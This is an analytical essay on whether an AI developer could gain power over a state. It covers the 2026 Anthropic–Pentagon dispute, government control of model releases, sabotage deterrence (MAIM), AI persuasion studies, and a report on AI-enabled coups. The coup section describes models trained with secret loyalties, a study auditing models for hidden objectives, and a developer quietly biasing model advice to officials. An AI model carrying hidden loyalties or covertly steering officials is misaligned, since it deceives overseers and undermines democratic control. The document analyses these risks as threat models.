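The most direct test so far began in February 2026. Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Defence officials warned they might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026).

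Anthropic sued in March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order let the Pentagon choose another supplier but barred it from telling military contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

A month later, an appeals court ruled the other way in a separate case under a different law. It voted two to one to uphold a label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

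The government did not take Anthropic's models, staff or computers. The company kept growing very fast during the dispute, though a temporary court order protected it from some of the measures for part of that time. But Anthropic failed to make the Pentagon accept its terms. The government could be harsh because OpenAI was ready to take Anthropic's place. If Claude had been far better than every other model, cutting it off would have hurt the military much more, and officials would have had a stronger reason either to give in or to seize the company.

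The case also showed that a supplier can have some power over an army. The appeals judges noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way overseas. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot check them as it checks hardware. Lin found no sound basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but if the Pentagon cannot check the model, it still has to trust the developer.

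### Control without a formal power

The White House has gained influence over other releases mainly by asking developers to cooperate. In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order asking developers to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the review was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

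By mid-July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also says that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) described the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

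The White House finalised a framework for testing AI models in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system. He notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

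Developers seem to have complied with requests they might have been able to refuse. They depend on the government for contracts, permits and favourable rules on chips, and they had seen what happened to Anthropic. But while the framework remains secret, the public cannot tell how much officials are directing the developers and how much the developers helped write the rules.

Some politicians want the state to own part of the AI developers. In June Trump suggested that it might be time for partial government ownership, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5 per cent government share in each leading developer. By November the government owned stakes in 40 companies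 of various kinds. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls these stakes bids for control.

A 5 per cent stake would not let the government run a developer, though it could be a first step towards confiscation. Altman presumably saw some advantage in offering the stake. It could tie the government's interests to the company's, because a government that profits when a developer's shares rise has a reason to protect it from competitors, lawsuits and regulators.

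Governments had the upper hand in most of these cases. However, no developer resisted outside court, and none had a capability that its government could not get from someone else.

### Would rival states sabotage the leader?

Foreign governments have fewer legal powers over a developer. They can ban its products, as Italy did with the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, or withhold equipment it needs. If they thought a project was about to give its home country control of the world, they might do much more.

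In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks, and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead.

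A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state following MAIM would have to act before its rival finished the project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that this is because, if a superintelligence gave its builder a decisive military advantage, other states could no longer deter that builder.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that today's projects are easy targets. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves. They recommend that states tell one another what they would attack and agree on inspections, so that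 a dispute does not turn into a war by accident.

### Would they see it coming?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could watch each other well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that states can count chips and data centres but may miss an advance in algorithms or training data. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state might lose the contest by overlooking a breakthrough, or start a war by mistaking an ordinary cloud-computing project for one.

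Kaplan's evidence about the importance of algorithms supports him, since a rival that tracked only data centres could misjudge Anthropic badly.

Even a state with good spies would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. A developer can automate slightly more of its research each month without any single step seeming worth a war. This may already be happening. METR thought that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and no state is publicly known to have sabotaged the company in response.

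Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact limit. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere.

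### Would sabotage work, and would it escalate?

Developers can recover from sabotage by restoring backups, rebuilding data centres and moving training elsewhere. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, is not confident that sabotage would cause even a few months' delay, and questions what a few months would achieve. But a six-month delay could eliminate a six-month lead if the saboteur slowed the leader without slowing its followers. The saboteur might have to do this repeatedly.

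*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that laboratories would also need enough security to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but not so much that rival states could no longer see their progress and interfere. Developers and governments have little reason to aim for that middle level.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. They argue that a country loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. If sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of success, continuing gives the country a 30 per cent chance of keeping a programme it would certainly lose by stopping. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a country only if an attack would do it further harm, or if it gets something in return for stopping, such as a promise that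 its rival will stop too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a country towards less provocative methods and make it divert money from research to protection.

The would-be saboteur might also decide not to act. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders could prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mowshowitz notes that states have seldom attacked to stop dangerous projects, and that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would do enough to stop it from building a bomb. *Against racing to AGI* adds that this kind of deterrence would probably be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would change what rivals had to watch and attack.

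Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. Other researchers at RAND look for ways to make attacks less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint.

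Sabotage is a real possibility, but a developer's opponents could not count on it working. Sabotage would also bring the developer closer to its own government. If China bombed an American company's data centre in Texas, it would be attacking the United States, so the United States would have a reason to protect the company and a stronger reason to control what it did.

### A company that does not need to fight

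Christiano's doubts about small developers did not extend to major powers, so it matters a lot whether a company could gain control of one. Kokotajlo imagined this happening, and argued in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small entities commonly gain control of large ones.

If a developer with 0.05 per cent of world output gained control of the American government, it would have authority over the world's largest military budget and an economy 500 times its own size. To reach that size through its own growth, the developer would have to double its output about nine times. Even a captured government can direct only part of its country's economy, but the developer would also control the authority most likely to confiscate its assets.

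Lobbying has had mixed results so far. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws that much of the industry favoured, but in December Trump signed an executive order against those state laws. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation. When developers have opposing aims, their lobbying partly cancels out. Influence over AI policy is also still far from control of an army.

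Merging AI projects might give a developer more power than lobbying could. Suppose a government feared that a rival state was about to build superintelligence, and combined its country's AI companies into one national project. The government would own the project, but it would need the companies' researchers to run it and probably their models for advice. Officials who could not judge the work themselves would come to depend on the researchers or AI systems they were supposed to supervise.

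Nationalising the developer would therefore not settle who was in charge. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. They expect a race to make this worse, because a project that had to move quickly and secretly would exclude the public.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report. People who try to seize power illegally have always needed help from many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. If AI did these helpers' work, their refusal would no longer be an obstacle.

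The report describes three ways this could happen. A government might replace its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader. Someone might train AI systems to have a secret loyalty, which would remain as other organisations adopted those systems. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattack.

A head of state would find it easiest to demand open loyalty. A developer's leaders would be better placed to create secret loyalties or keep the best systems for themselves, because they train the models and have them first.

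Researchers can sometimes find a hidden objective in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue one and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model questions, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. A government that uses a developer's model as an online service has much the same access as the team that failed.

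Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train their models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect the models for secret loyalties, and protect them against tampering. They also want developers to tell others what their systems can do and share access to the most powerful ones, so that no small group has a monopoly. They think governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid putting large numbers of AI systems under one person's command.

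Some of these safeguards would restrain a government as much as a company. A model that refused illegal orders would have to refuse them from a president too. Such limits may be hard to agree on. In its dispute with Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon treated the company's restrictions as a risk to national security.

### How persuasive is AI?

Persuasion could help a developer win elections, recruit officials or calm the public. It is also one of the few narrow capabilities that researchers can measure directly on people.

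For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 AI models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views about 40 per cent more than reading a short message it had written. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent. Tailoring its arguments to each person made much less difference.

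When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the average effect was about 16 points, and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Roughly 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained a month later. The most persuasive models tended to make more false claims.

Chatbots were less persuasive when people already had strong opinions. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

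In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it did about as well as a person. Tailoring arguments mattered more in this study than in Hackenburg and colleagues' work.

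Effects of this size could decide a close election. Suppose a developer's chatbot talked to a tenth of the voters and switched 3 per cent of them from the opponent to its preferred candidate. That candidate would gain 0.3 points and the opponent would lose 0.3, changing the margin by 0.6 points. That would have been enough to reverse the 2020 presidential result in Georgia, where the margin was about 0.2 points, but not the 2024 result in Wisconsin, where it was about 0.9 points.

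Real campaigns would probably have less effect than the experiments, because the researchers paid people to take part and opposing candidates could use chatbots too. But all three studies used models from early 2025 or before, and newer models may be more persuasive. None of the studies tested whether AI could persuade a general to join a coup or a minister to hand over power.

Even a successful campaign would only put a politician in office, and that politician might turn against the developer, as one of the rulers the East India Company chose for Bengal turned against the Company. A developer might gain more by influencing officials who asked its model for advice every day. A slight bias in thousands of answers would be hard to notice, and the officials would still believe they were making their own decisions.

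### Time, dependence and unity

A government that sees the danger early has most of the advantages. In 2026 developers announced their most dangerous capabilities publicly, and the White House was restricting access to new models just over three months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview. If a developer's lead became overwhelming within six months, officials would have time to issue an order or seize a data centre, but not to win an antitrust case. The first full ruling in the Anthropic dispute took six months. Reviews before release would also miss a system the developer never released.

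Early warning is less useful once the government cannot manage without the developer. The Pentagon could drop Claude because another company had a comparable model. If a single developer's systems ran a country's armed forces, tax collection and cyber defences, officials could not switch them off without disabling the state. Buying from several developers reduces this danger only while several have models worth buying. The developer would also depend on the state for electricity, chips and legal protection until it controlled enough physical capital to supply itself.

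The outcome also depends on how united each side is. American judges disagreed about how far the government could go against Anthropic, and Trump spoke of partnership with AI companies while his administration was fighting one of them in court. A developer could exploit such divisions by supporting one faction against another, and it would probably have to, since the peaceful takeover Kokotajlo describes needs people inside the government willing to cooperate.

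Developers are also divided internally. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Employees this powerful could also refuse to help executives defy the law, or warn the government. They will lose this power as AI takes over their work, and so will soldiers and civil servants. An executive or president with enough obedient AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.
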